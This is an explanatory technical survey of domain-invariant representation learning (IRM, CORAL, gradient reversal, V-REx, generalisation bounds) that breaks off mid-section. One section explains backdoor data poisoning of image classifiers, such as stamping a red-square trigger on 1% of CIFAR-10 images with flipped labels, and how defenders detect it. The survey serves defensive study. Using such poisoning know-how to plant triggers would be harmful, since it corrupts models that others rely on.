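# Domain-Invariant Features, Generalisation to Unseen Domains, and Backdoor Detection

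## Domains, stable features and backdoors

Domain-invariant representation learning is a group of machine-learning methods that train a model to rely on features that stay stable when the source of the data changes. Researchers developed it because models often work well on data like their training data but badly on data from other sources. Some researchers now propose using it for security too. An attacker who can tamper with training data can teach a model to react to a hidden signal, and a method that discards unreliable features might also discard that signal.

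A domain is a source or condition of data with its own statistical distribution, such as photographs, sketches, or the pictures from one camera. Chen and Seghouane (2026), in *Projection Pursuit CPCANet for Domain Generalization*, formally define a domain in the usual way, as a joint distribution of inputs X and labels Y. Two domains can therefore differ in how their inputs look, in how often each label occurs, or in which labels go with similar inputs. Many papers use the term "environment" instead.

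A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data, but not because of what the label means. The field's stock example is the landscape behind a cow. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran pictures of cows through a commercial image-recognition service. Its top label for a cow in a pasture was "cow", but its top five labels for a cow on a beach included "water", "beach" and "seashore", and not "cow". In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) added camels in a thought experiment. If most cows in the training pictures stand on grass and most camels on sand, a network can reach a low training error by labelling green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel".

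Ordinary training does nothing to discourage the use of such a feature. It pools all n training examples and adjusts the model f to minimise the average error, (1/n) Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), a procedure known as empirical risk minimisation. Suppose the pictures come from two countries, and 80% of the cows stand on grass in one and 90% in the other. If camels and sand follow the same proportions and each country supplies half the pictures, the landscape rule is right for 85% of the pool. In a third country, where only 10% of cows stand on grass and 10% of camels on sand, it is right for 10%. The link between cows and grass varied between the first two countries, which was a warning sign, but pooling hid it. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed to keep the countries apart and look for features whose link with the label does not vary. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) gives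 the rationale that correlations that are stable across environments are more likely to be the "true" ones. They are not certain to be, because an accidental correlation can hold in both countries.

Beery and colleagues also measured the loss of accuracy using camera traps, which fire when an animal passes, so no photographer chooses the scene. A classifier trained on ten camera locations got 19.06% of new pictures from those locations wrong, and 41.04% of pictures from nine locations it had never seen. Cropping each picture to the animal reduced the error rates to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the rate at new locations was still more than double, so the scenery was probably not the only cause. Those networks date from 2018, but the difficulty has persisted. On a later benchmark of camera-trap pictures from four locations, Chen and Seghouane report 49.0% accuracy for ordinary training with a standard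 network, and 47.5% for their own method of extracting shared features.

In domain generalisation, a model trains on several labelled domains and must then predict well on a new one from which it had no data, such as a camera location that supplied no training pictures. Domain adaptation is easier because unlabelled data from the new domain are available during training; *CLIP-Powered Domain Generalization and Domain Adaptation* (2025) defines both. The cow problem becomes one of adaptation if unlabelled beach photographs are available. Without them, we have to assume something about how the training domains relate to the new one. *Rural Readiness* (2026) considers all the classifiers whose error stays under some bound on every training domain. If we assume nothing about that relationship, the training data cannot rule out the classifier in this set that does worst on the new domain. Invariance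 is one possible assumption.

### Three conditions with one name

A neural network turns an input X into a vector of features, the representation Z, and its last layer predicts Y from Z. Calling Z "invariant" means that it meets some stability condition across domains, and the literature uses the word for three different conditions. Shui, Wang and Gagné (2021), in *On the benefits of representation regularization in invariance based domain generalization*, list them side by side in terms of averages. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, state them for whole distributions. With D for the domain, and d and d′ for any two domains, they are:

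- Marginal invariance: Z has the same distribution in every domain, P(Z | D = d) = P(Z | D = d′).
- Class-conditional invariance: Z has the same distribution within each class, P(Z | Y = y, D = d) = P(Z | Y = y, D = d′).
- Predictive invariance: Y has the same relation to Z, P(Y | Z = z, D = d) = P(Y | Z = z, D = d′).

Terminology varies between papers, and "conditional" can refer to different properties. *Domain Invariant Representation Learning with Domain Density Transformations* (2021) uses "conditional distribution alignment" for a stable relation of Y to Z, while Shui and colleagues use "feature conditional invariance" for a stable Z within each class. Alignment generally means training that makes the distribution of features similar across domains.

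A yes/no feature and two domains, A and B, are enough to distinguish the conditions. In the first three rows of the table below, camels make up half of the animals in A and a tenth of those in B. Arjovsky and colleagues use these proportions in one of their examples. In the last row, camels make up half of the animals in both domains. Each cell gives the figure for A, then for B.

| Feature Z | Pictures with Z | Pictures labelled "camel" that have Z | Pictures with Z that are labelled "camel" |
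|---|---|---|---|
| A hump, always recognised | 50%, 10% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| A hump, detected on 80% of camels and, wrongly, on 20% of cows | 50%, 26% | 80%, 80% | 80%, 31% |
| A hump, always recognised, but 10% of labels are wrong | 50%, 10% | 90%, 50% | 90%, 90% |
| Sand, under 90% of camels and 10% of cows in A, the reverse in B | 50%, 50% | 90%, 10% | 90%, 10% |

The perfect hump detector fails marginal invariance only because B has fewer camels, while sand passes even though it is badly misleading in B. Enforcing marginal invariance here limits accuracy in B. A model that is perfect in A labels half the pictures there "camel". If it must also label half the pictures in B "camel", it can be right on at most 60% of them, made up of the 10% that are camels and the 50% that are cows labelled "cow".

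The imperfect detector has class-conditional invariance, but its alarms mean something different in each domain, since in B most of them come from the far more numerous cows. With noisy labels, a feature can instead have predictive invariance without class-conditional invariance. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that when labels are noisy and only the mix of inputs changes, class-conditional matching will almost always reject every informative representation with predictive invariance, even though the raw input already has it.

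Much of this trouble comes from differences in class shares between domains. Shui and colleagues prove that when all classes are equally common in every domain, exact class-conditional invariance implies both marginal and predictive invariance. *Domain Density Transformations* points out that marginal and predictive invariance can hold together only if class shares are the same in every domain. This is because P(Y) is the average of P(Y | Z) over the distribution of Z, so if P(Y | Z) and P(Z) are the same in every domain, P(Y) must be too.

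None of the conditions makes a feature useful. A constant feature has marginal and class-conditional invariance but predicts nothing, so training objectives add an invariance term to the usual error instead of replacing it. Gradient reversal adds a term for marginal invariance, and invariant risk minimisation (IRM) adds one for predictive invariance. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2021) defines invariance relative to a stated family of domains, and a condition that holds across the training domains may fail on a new one. Shui and colleagues built a toy case in which a contorted representation had both class-conditional and predictive invariance across two training domains and made no errors on them. Its error rate was ε on a new domain that differed from one of the training domains by a small amount ε, measured within each class.

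### Backdoors

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that makes a model give an attacker's chosen output when the input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) introduced the attack for neural networks in *BadNets*. They considered users who outsource training and then check the model's accuracy on held-out examples, so the attack had to leave that accuracy intact. Their backdoored classifier classified stop signs bearing a sticker as speed-limit signs, while its accuracy on unmarked signs fell by less than one percentage point.

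In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) planted a backdoor in CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. They added a small red square to a random 1% of the photographs and changed the labels of those 500 to class 0. The victim then trains a network on the data as usual. The network has to learn what the objects look like to classify the other 99%. In the altered 1%, only the square predicts the label, so learning the square as well reduces the network's average error. Anyone who later adds the square to a picture of a horse can expect the network to classify it as class 0. The red square is called the trigger, class 0 is the target label, and training data with such examples inserted are poisoned data.

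Patches are the simplest kind of trigger. In *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also catalogue faint overlays, slight warps of the whole image, and ordinary objects such as glasses. In "clean-label" attacks, the poisoned images keep plausible labels. Some attackers edit the weights of a trained model instead of poisoning its data, and changing the training objective cannot prevent these attacks.

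Researchers measure a backdoor attack by clean accuracy, the share of inputs without a trigger that the model classifies correctly, and attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that it assigns the target label. The attacker wants both to be high, while a defender wants an attack success rate near zero without lowering clean accuracy much. Definitions of attack success rate differ, which can mislead readers. Liu and colleagues count only triggered inputs whose true class is not the target, whereas the formula in Abbasi and colleagues counts all triggered inputs. With ten equally common classes, a model that ignores the trigger and classifies every input correctly scores 0% on the first definition and 10% on the second.

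Detectors usually produce a suspicion score rather than a yes-or-no answer, so they need another measure, AUC. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random bad case above a random good one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It does not account for how rare the bad cases are. A detector that flags 95% of the 500 poisoned photographs and only 5% of the 49,500 clean ones raises 2,950 alarms, of which 2,475 are false.

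### Four tasks for a defender

"Backdoor defence" covers jobs that start from different materials and end in different answers. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, who ran 11,492 pairings of attacks with defences, sort the defences by the stage at which they act. Four tasks correspond to those stages:

- Finding poisoned training examples. The defender has the 50,000 photographs and wants a list of the 500. AUC over photographs is a natural measure.
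- Training a clean model despite them. The starting point is the same, but the product is a model, and success means a low attack success rate with clean accuracy preserved. The defender may never learn which photographs were bad, or whether any were.
- Deciding whether a finished model has a backdoor. The defender has the network and perhaps a few clean pictures, but often no training set. There is one verdict per model, so here AUC compares models with models, and estimating it takes a collection of clean and backdoored networks.
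- Flagging a triggered input in use. The model is already running, and the defender judges each picture as it arrives. Every false alarm turns away a legitimate input.

Removing a backdoor from a finished model is a further job, which Wu and colleagues place in the same stage as detecting one.

Success at one defence task is weak evidence of success at another. A training method can make a model ignore a trigger without identifying the trigger, and a detector can recognise a backdoored model without finding the poisoned training images. *Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) tabulates what attackers and defenders control, and shows that someone who downloads a dataset controls the data and the training, while someone who downloads a finished model controls neither. An invariance term is applied during training, so only the person who downloads the dataset can use one directly.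 Using invariant features to detect backdoors in finished models or incoming images is a separate proposal that needs its own tests.

### The trigger as a spurious feature

A backdoor trigger resembles a spurious feature in that both predict a label without determining it, as grass predicts "cow" and a red square predicts class 0. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) treats triggers as features that an adversary adds to the input, which introduce spurious correlations with the target. Liu and colleagues go further and call the trigger "precisely a spurious feature". They treat the poisoned data and the real world as two domains. A picture with the trigger has the target label with probability 1 in the poisoned data, but a sticker on a real stop sign does not change what the sign means. Because the relation between trigger and label differs across the two domains,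 the trigger lacks predictive invariance, and training that enforces such invariance should stop a model from relying on the trigger or on grass. This argument rests on definitions. Liu and colleagues note that only a few studies have approached backdoors this way, and they offer invariant learning as a defence that could be adapted, not as one that already works.

The comparison needs a second domain of clean data in which the trigger appears but has no relation to the label, and a defender who knowingly had such data would have much less of a problem. Usually the defender has only a set of training domains, any of which the attacker may have reached. Suppose the attacker stamps the red square on 1% of the photographs and 1% of the sketches, always with the same target label. The square then has exactly the same relation to the label in both domains, whereas a photographed cow and a sketched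 one share an outline at best. The trigger may therefore be the most stable feature in the data, and a method that rewards stability could rely on it more heavily than ordinary training does. Khaddaj and colleagues raise a related difficulty, that without assumptions about the data or the attack, nothing distinguishes a trigger from a naturally occurring feature.

If the attacker altered only the photographs, the defender seems better off, though perhaps not by much. Sketches that never contain the square can't show how it relates to the label in sketches.

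## Training objectives that make features invariant

Whether an invariance term could stop a network from relying on a red square, or on grass, depends on what the term compares across domains. Most of the methods in this section minimise a sum of the form

classification loss on the training domains + λ × (departure from invariance)

The number λ sets how much training accuracy to give up for invariance, and λ = 0 gives ordinary training. The methods differ mainly in how they measure departures from invariance.

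### Matching feature distributions

In *Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation*, Muandet, Balduzzi and Schölkopf (2013) proposed an early method called Domain-Invariant Component Analysis (DICA). In their motivating example, an instrument measures the cells in patients' blood samples, experts label the cells of some patients, and a classifier must then label the cells of a new patient. Each patient is a domain. The mix of cells varies between patients, but a cell's chemistry indicates its type in much the same way in all of them.

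DICA compares distributions with a kernel, a function k(x, x′) that scores how similar two examples are. A kernel implicitly turns each example into a long vector, and the average of these vectors over domain d, written μ_d, summarises the domain. For N domains with overall average μ̄, the dissimilarity is

V = (1/N) Σ_d ‖μ_d − μ̄‖²

With two domains, A and B, V is a quarter of ‖μ_A − μ_B‖². That squared distance equals the average similarity within A, plus the average similarity within B, minus twice the average similarity between A and B. Its square root is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which many later methods use for alignment. With the product x·x′ as the kernel, the MMD detects only differences in means. Muandet and colleagues prove that with a "characteristic" kernel, such as the Gaussian, V is zero only if every domain has the same distribution.

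DICA then looks for a small number of new features, defined by a matrix B, that maximise the ratio

(1/n) tr(BᵀL(L + nεI)⁻¹K²B) / tr(BᵀKQKB + BᵀKB)

K holds the similarities between all n training inputs, L holds those between their labels, and ε is a small smoothing constant. The numerator measures how well the new features preserve the relation between input and label. In the denominator, Q gives positive weight to pairs from the same domain and negative weight to pairs from different domains, so the first part is V computed on the new features. The second part keeps the features simple. Standard linear algebra solves the problem in one step. However, V measures only how much each new feature's average varies between domains, so the distributions may still differ when V is zero. DICA therefore encourages marginal invariance without guaranteeing it. The method also needs n × n matrices,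 which for the 50,000 photographs of CIFAR-10 would have 2.5 billion entries each.

Sun, Feng and Saenko (2015), in *Return of Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation*, compared covariances instead. The covariance matrix C of d features records how much each feature varies and how each pair varies together. Their method, CORAL, was for domain adaptation and left the network alone. It multiplies the labelled domain's features by C_A^(−1/2), which removes their correlations, and then by C_B^(1/2), which gives them the correlations of the new domain. A classifier then trains on the result. *Deep CORAL* (2016) turned the comparison into a loss that can train the network itself. In the notation of *Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Domain Adaptation Techniques for Image Recognition* (2021), with A and B for the two domains, it is

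CORAL loss = ‖C_A − C_B‖² / 4d²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. Suppose two features have mean 0 and variance 1 in both domains, but their correlation is 0.8 in A and −0.8 in B. Looking at one feature at a time reveals no difference, but the CORAL loss is 2 × 1.6² / 16 = 0.32. For domain generalisation, the same loss can compare the training domains with one another, an approach that *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) lists in its review of the field.

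Marginal invariance requires more than equal covariances. Suppose a feature is always −1 or +1, with equal probability, in one domain and follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 in another. The CORAL loss for this feature is zero because the variances match, even though the distributions differ. *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) acknowledges that CORAL captures only second-order statistics, but reports that it works fairly well in practice.

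### Training against a discriminator

Instead of choosing a statistic in advance, Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, added a second classifier, the discriminator, which is trained to predict an example's domain from Z. The method is called domain-adversarial training because the feature extractor is trained to increase the discriminator's error. If even a well-trained discriminator does no better than chance, Z has the same distribution in both domains, which is marginal invariance.

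The network has three sets of weights: θ_f for the feature extractor that computes Z, θ_y for the label predictor and θ_d for the discriminator. With L_y for the error in predicting labels and L_d for the error in predicting domains, the objective is

E(θ_f, θ_y, θ_d) = Σ L_y − λ Σ L_d

Training searches for θ_f and θ_y that minimise E, and for θ_d that maximises it. Because L_d has a minus sign in E, maximising E over θ_d makes the discriminator as accurate as possible. The solution is a saddle point, where changing θ_f and θ_y alone cannot lower E and changing θ_d alone cannot raise it.

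One full update, with step size η, goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of pictures from both domains and compute Z for each.
2. Compute L_y on the labelled pictures and L_d on all of them.
3. Improve the label predictor: θ_y ← θ_y − η ∂L_y/∂θ_y.
4. Improve the discriminator: θ_d ← θ_d − η ∂L_d/∂θ_d.
5. Change the feature extractor so that labels become easier to predict and domains harder: θ_f ← θ_f − η (∂L_y/∂θ_f − λ ∂L_d/∂θ_f).

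Suppose one weight in the feature extractor controls how strongly Z reflects the background, and increasing it would reduce both the label loss and the domain loss, with ∂L_y/∂θ = −0.2 and ∂L_d/∂θ = −0.5. Let η = 0.1. Training on the label loss alone would raise the weight by 0.02. With λ = 1, the update is −0.1 × (−0.2 + 0.5) = −0.03, so the weight falls and Z carries less of the background. With λ = 0.2, the update is +0.01, because the background's benefit for predicting labels now outweighs the penalty for making the domain easier to predict.

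Standard software only performs descent on a single loss, so to carry out step 5, Ganin and Lempitsky placed a "gradient reversal layer" between the feature extractor and the discriminator. The layer passes Z forward unchanged, but multiplies the discriminator's gradient by −λ when the software works backward to compute how each weight affects the loss. Ordinary descent on L_y + L_d then carries out all three weight updates. The discriminator is not needed after training.

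Ganin and Lempitsky designed this method for adaptation, with one labelled and one unlabelled domain. With several labelled training domains, the discriminator needs one output per domain, and L_y can be computed on all of them. In either setting, a large L_d is good evidence that the features match across domains only if the discriminator is close to the best possible one, because a poor discriminator also has a large L_d.

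### Matching within each class

Marginal alignment is flawed when class proportions differ between domains. In the earlier example, camels made up half the animals in domain A and a tenth of those in B. Given equal numbers of pictures from each, a discriminator that assigns every picture with a hump to A is right for 50 out of every 60 such pictures. Gradient reversal would therefore train the feature extractor to discard information about the hump, which is the best evidence that the animal is a camel.

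Class-conditional alignment repairs this by comparing camels only with camels and cows only with cows. Its penalty has the form

Σ_y Σ_(d<d′) distance( P(Z | Y = y, D = d), P(Z | Y = y, D = d′) )

The distance can again be MMD, or the success of a discriminator that also receives the class. Every camel has a hump in both domains, so the hump no longer helps identify a picture's domain, however rare camels are in B. Sand, which marginal alignment missed, now incurs a large penalty because a far larger share of camels stand on sand in A than in B.

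Matching features within classes requires labels in every domain. These are available in domain generalisation, but in domain adaptation the new domain has none, so a method has to use guessed labels. Noisy labels also cause the problem described earlier, that matching within classes can reject features with predictive invariance.

### One classifier for every domain

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) leaves the distribution of the features alone and compares the best classifiers that can be built on them. Let Φ be the function that computes Z from X, w the classifier on top, and R_d(w∘Φ) the average loss of the two together in domain d. Arjovsky and colleagues pose a constrained problem:

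minimise Σ_d R_d(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, subject to w being a best possible classifier on Φ in every training domain d

A small regression problem illustrates the constraint. A variable X₁ has variance σ², Y is X₁ plus noise of variance σ², and X₂ is Y plus noise of variance 1. Arjovsky and colleagues set σ² to 10 in one domain and 20 in the other. The best multiple of X₁ for predicting Y is 1 in both domains, so X₁ satisfies the constraint. X₂ violates it because its best multiple is 0.952 in the first domain and 0.976 in the second. The difference is small, but a rule based on X₂ would fail completely in a domain where X₂ is set to a million regardless of Y. Marginal alignment would reject X₁ as well, because its variance differs between the domains.

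For squared error and for the usual classification loss, the constraint is equivalent to a statement about averages:

E[Y | Φ(X) = h, D = d] = E[Y | Φ(X) = h, D = d′] for every feature value h that occurs in both domains

With two classes, the average of Y determines its whole distribution, so this is predictive invariance. In regression it is weaker, because the spread of Y around its average may differ between domains. The final clause limits the comparison to feature values that the domains share. If one component of Z is +1 for photographs and −1 for sketches, no value of Z occurs in both domains, so the condition holds whatever else Z contains. The sketches without red squares are a partial case, since IRM has no second domain in which to check what the square predicts. Arjovsky and colleagues recognise the general difficulty of domains that do not overlap, and allow only linear classifiers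 w in the hope that a simple rule fitted where there are data also holds elsewhere.

The constrained problem is hard to solve, because checking the constraint for any candidate Φ means finding the best classifier in each domain. The practical version, IRMv1, replaces the constraint with a penalty. It treats Φ as the whole predictor, multiplies its output by a fixed number w = 1, and minimises

Σ_d [ R_d(Φ) + λ (∂R_d(w·Φ)/∂w at w = 1)² ]

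The derivative shows whether scaling all the predictions up or down would reduce the loss in domain d. It is negative if the predictor is too cautious in that domain and positive if it is overconfident. Checking the derivative takes much less computation than checking the original condition, but it is a weaker test because it gives only one number per domain, while the original condition covers every shared feature value. Arjovsky and colleagues note that a predictor can have zero penalty without being invariant.

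### A penalty on unequal losses

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) proposes a simpler penalty, V-REx, on the variance of the losses across the m training domains:

Σ_d R_d + β Var(R₁, …, R_m)

Equal losses follow from predictive invariance if the examples are equally hard to predict in every domain, but they are not one of the three invariance conditions themselves. The V-REx paper presents them as a route to invariant prediction. However, V-REx penalises differences in loss whether they come from a poor model or from noise that no model could predict. In the regression problem above, predicting Y from X₁ gives a squared error of 10 in the first domain and 20 in the second, purely because of noise, so V-REx penalises it. Predicting Y from X₂ gives an error of 1 in both domains and incurs no penalty. V-REx would therefore select X₂, which is the wrong variable,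 while IRM would correctly select X₁. The paper also reports that V-REx performs poorly when the noise in Y varies between domains.

V-REx has an advantage over IRM when domains differ in their mix of inputs. If the relation between X and Y is the same everywhere, the raw input already satisfies IRM's condition, so IRM does not push the model to improve on a domain where it does badly. V-REx does, because the higher loss there adds to the variance in loss across domains, which V-REx penalises.

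### The coloured digits

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on a task where they knew which feature was spurious. They took handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and labelled 0–4 as class 0 and 5–9 as class 1. They then flipped each label with probability 25%, so a digit's shape predicted its label only 75% of the time. They also coloured each digit red or green. The colour agreed with the noisy label 80% of the time in one training domain and 90% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test domain.

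Colour matches the label as often here as landscape does in the cow example, so a rule based on colour is right 85% of the time on the pooled training data and 10% of the time in the test domain. A rule based on shape is right 75% of the time in both, so ordinary training should favour colour. Using shape as well as colour doesn't raise the 85%, because whenever the two disagree on the training data, colour is more likely to be right.

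The penalties can reverse this preference. A model that uses only colour might assign 85% probability to the label the colour indicates. Its average logarithmic loss is then 0.51 in the 80% domain, where it is overconfident, and 0.34 in the 90% domain, where it is underconfident. A model that uses only shape, with a probability of 75%, has a loss of 0.56 in both domains. The colour model has the lower total loss, 0.85 compared with 1.12. But the IRMv1 penalty, before multiplying by λ, is 0.015 for the colour model and zero for the shape model, so the shape model has the lower penalised loss once λ exceeds about 19. The V-REx penalty, before multiplying by β, is 0.0075 for the colour model and zero for the shape model, which gives a threshold for β of about 37. Real networks can also mix the two features, so these thresholds are only indicative.

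Arjovsky and colleagues trained small neural networks and averaged the results over ten runs:

| Training method | Accuracy in the training domains | Accuracy in the test domain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on digits without colour | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without colour | 75% | 75% |

In the test domain, ordinary training scored far below the 50% expected from guessing. Its 87.4% accuracy in training is higher than any rule using colour and shape should average, so the network had presumably memorised some of the mislabelled digits. IRM scored 16.6 points lower than ordinary training in training and almost 50 points higher in test, where it was still about six points below the network trained without colour. Arjovsky and colleagues found that IRM's predictions were only approximately invariant, especially at extreme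 feature values, where there were few examples.

The design makes test accuracy very sensitive to any remaining use of colour. Because the agreement rates are 80%, 90% and 10%, a model's test accuracy should be eight times its accuracy in the 80% domain minus seven times its accuracy in the 90% domain. For the colour rule this gives 8 × 80 − 7 × 90 = 10. Equal accuracy in the two training domains implies the same accuracy in test, which is why equalising losses works so well on this task. By the same formula, IRM's drop from 70.8% to 66.9% could come from a gap of only half a point between the training domains.

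With the same settings as IRM, V-REx reached 68.7% in the test domain. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* notes that some of the results in this comparison came from tuning on the test domain, which isn't possible when that domain is unseen. On a benchmark version of the task, with settings chosen from the training domains alone, ordinary training, IRM and V-REx all scored about 52%. The paper also made the task harder by varying the mix of classes, digits or shades between training domains, and tried 340 random settings at each level of imbalance. At severe levels, IRM never beat guessing, while V-REx did so with 4.4% of the settings for classes, 23.7% for digits and 2.0% for shades.

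On the original task, marginal alignment would barely penalise colour, because about half the digits are red in every domain. Class-conditional alignment would penalise it, because the share of red digits within each class changes between the training domains. Arjovsky and colleagues accept that class-conditional alignment could in principle solve the task as well as IRM does, since the digit shapes and class shares are the same in every domain. If some domains had more sevens and fewer fives, class-conditional alignment would start to penalise shape too.

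### Recent changes to the objectives

Two methods from 2026 keep class-conditional alignment but change what it aligns. In *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions*, Yeom, Chae and colleagues (2026) treat differences in class shares and differences in how a class looks as separate problems. Their method, RC-ALIGN, computes the average Z of each class in each domain. The alignment loss for a photographed dog is low if its Z is closer to the average Z of sketched dogs and of painted dogs than to the averages of other classes. This aligns the class averages across domains without constraining the rest of each class's distribution. Training holds out each domain in turn to simulate an unseen one. For differing class shares, Yeom and colleagues rely on the ordinary classification loss, arguing that such differences do less harm when the error on every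 class is low.

Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, question whether all domains should share the same invariant features. They imagine four domains and two features. The first feature equals the label in domains 1 and 2 and is noise in domains 3 and 4, and the reverse is true of the second. Full class-conditional alignment discards both features because neither has the same distribution within each class across all four domains, even though each predicts the label perfectly in two of them. The example assumes that the model knows which pair of domains an input belongs to. If the noise takes the same values as the label, an input whose two features disagree could have come from either pair, and the model can't tell from the input which feature to use. This ambiguity is less likely with domains such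 as sketches and photographs, which are easier to tell apart.

The MESSI method learns the grouping during training. A pretrained image network turns each picture x into a vector u, and six small networks, the "experts", each compute their own features z⁽ᵐ⁾ from u. A router also takes u as input and assigns the experts weights π_m(x) that add up to 1. The final representation is the weighted sum Z = Σ_m π_m(x) z⁽ᵐ⁾, from which a classifier predicts the label. The router never receives the domain's name, so the model can process pictures from an unseen domain.

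In each training batch, the alignment step works as follows:

1. For every expert m, class c and domain i, average the router's weight π_m(x) over the pictures of class c from domain i. Call this ρ. It shows how much of that group the expert handles.
2. For every pair of domains i and j that both have pictures of class c in the batch, compute a = s(4ρ_i) × s(4ρ_j), where s(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).
3. Measure the distance W between the expert's features for class c in domain i and those in domain j. W is an optimal-transport cost, roughly the smallest average squared distance over all ways of pairing up the two sets, with an extra term that smooths the pairing.
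4. Add up a × W over all experts, classes and pairs of domains to get the alignment loss.

The full objective is

classification loss + 0.01 × alignment + 0.02 × (indecision + imbalance + redundancy)

Indecision is the entropy of the router's weights, which is lowest when the router sends each image to a single expert. Imbalance grows when some experts receive more images than others overall, and redundancy grows when different experts compute similar features. The alignment loss does not adjust the weights a, so the router learns mainly from the classification loss and the indecision and imbalance terms.

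The grouping is softer than the name "subset-shared" suggests. If an expert handles none of a class in either domain, a is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and if the expert handles the whole class in both domains, a is about 0.96. Every expert therefore applies some alignment to every pair of domains that share the class. Step 3 also uses all the pictures of a class, including those that the router sends mostly to other experts. MESSI thus enforces approximate class-conditional invariance, up to about four times as strongly for some pairs as for others.

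Nguyen and colleagues tested the parts of their method on PACS, a benchmark of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, training on three of these domains and testing on the fourth. The same architecture without alignment or the terms for indecision and imbalance averaged 89.1%. Aligning all pairs equally reduced this to 87.1%, and aligning randomly chosen pairs reduced it to 87.0%. The full method reached 90.9%. Removing only the terms for indecision and imbalance lowered this to 89.0%, and removing only alignment lowered it to 86.9%, so the gain over the plain architecture seems to need both parts. Training with optimal transport is about three times slower than with MMD.

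A separate test on PACS varied the weight on class-conditional alignment and trained a probe to identify the domain from the features. With no alignment, the probe was right 93.4% of the time and the model's accuracy on the unseen domain was 89.2%. A weight of 0.01 raised the model's accuracy to 91.7% and lowered the probe's only to 89.5%. A weight of 10 lowered the probe's accuracy to 34.6%, close to chance for three domains, but the model's accuracy fell to 16.1%.

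## Proofs about accuracy on unseen domains

A representation can carry almost no information about the domain and still be useless on a new one, as the strongest alignment in the PACS test showed. Several theorems help explain why. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) proves a bound for domain adaptation with two classes, from a labelled domain S to an unlabelled domain T. Much of this work relies on that bound.

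### A bound for domain adaptation

Let H be the set of classifiers that training can choose from, and let ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) be the error rates of a classifier h in the two domains. Every h in H satisfies

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ*

Training reduces ε_S(h) directly. The distance d(S, T) compares unlabelled inputs. Two classifiers from H may disagree at different rates in S and T. The largest difference between those two rates, over all pairs in H, is ½ d(S, T). The joint error λ* is the lowest value of ε_S + ε_T that any single classifier in H achieves. If λ* is large, no classifier in H works well in both domains, so training on S is unlikely to find a good one for T.

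A numerical example shows how the proof works. Suppose h is wrong on 5% of S, and the best joint classifier, h*, is wrong on 2% of S and 3% of T, so λ* is 5%. In S, h and h* can disagree only where at least one is wrong, which is at most 7% of S. If ½ d(S, T) is 10 percentage points, they disagree on at most 17% of T. Since h* is wrong on 3% of T, h is wrong on at most 20% of T, which is the sum of h's error on S (5%), ½ d(S, T) (10%) and λ* (5%).

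Ben-David and colleagues also show how to estimate a closely related distance by training a classifier to tell S from T, as the discriminator does in gradient reversal. With m unlabelled examples from each domain, the bound gains another term, 4√((2v ln 2m + ln(2/δ)) / m), where v is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the classifiers in H are, and 1 − δ is the confidence level. For linear classifiers on 99 features, v is 100. Even with 50,000 pictures from each domain and 95% confidence, the extra term is 0.86, so the bound permits almost any error rate and is more useful for identifying what affects accuracy than for predicting it.

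Alignment methods apply the bound to the features Z instead of the raw inputs. If Z has the same distribution in both domains, the distance is zero. But alignment does not reduce λ*, and estimating λ* requires labels from T. λ* is also now defined over classifiers that receive only Z, so changing the feature extractor can increase it.

### Perfect alignment with reversed labels

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of this. Each input is a single number x, spread evenly over an interval. The feature extractor adds 1 to inputs from S and subtracts 1 from inputs from T.

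| Domain | Range of x | Label is 1 when | Range of z | Label is 1 when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | −1 to 0 | x > −½ | 0 to 1 | z > ½ |
| T | 1 to 2 | x < 1½ | 0 to 1 | z < ½ |

On the raw inputs, the rule "label 1 if x is between −½ and 1½" makes no errors in either domain, so λ* is 0. The feature z has the same distribution in both domains, which is perfect marginal invariance. However, each value of z has opposite labels in S and T, so any classifier's two error rates add up to 1, and λ* rises to 1. A model that makes no errors in S is wrong on every input from T. Ben-David's bound still holds, but it no longer excludes any error rate.

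Class-conditional alignment would detect the reversal, because examples of class 1 lie above ½ in S and below ½ in T, but it would need labels from T.

Zhao and colleagues also proved an upper bound that replaces λ* with the average difference between the two domains' labelling rules. If both domains have the same rule, that term is zero, and low error in S plus matching distributions is enough to ensure low error in the other domain. But the rule must be the same as a function of Z. In their example, a single rule fitted all the raw inputs, but the two domains no longer shared a rule after feature extraction.

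### The cost of different class shares

Marginal alignment has a further cost when class shares differ between domains. Zhao and colleagues measure differences with the Jensen–Shannon distance, d_JS, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. They prove that, for two classes,

ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ (d_JS(Y) − d_JS(Z))²

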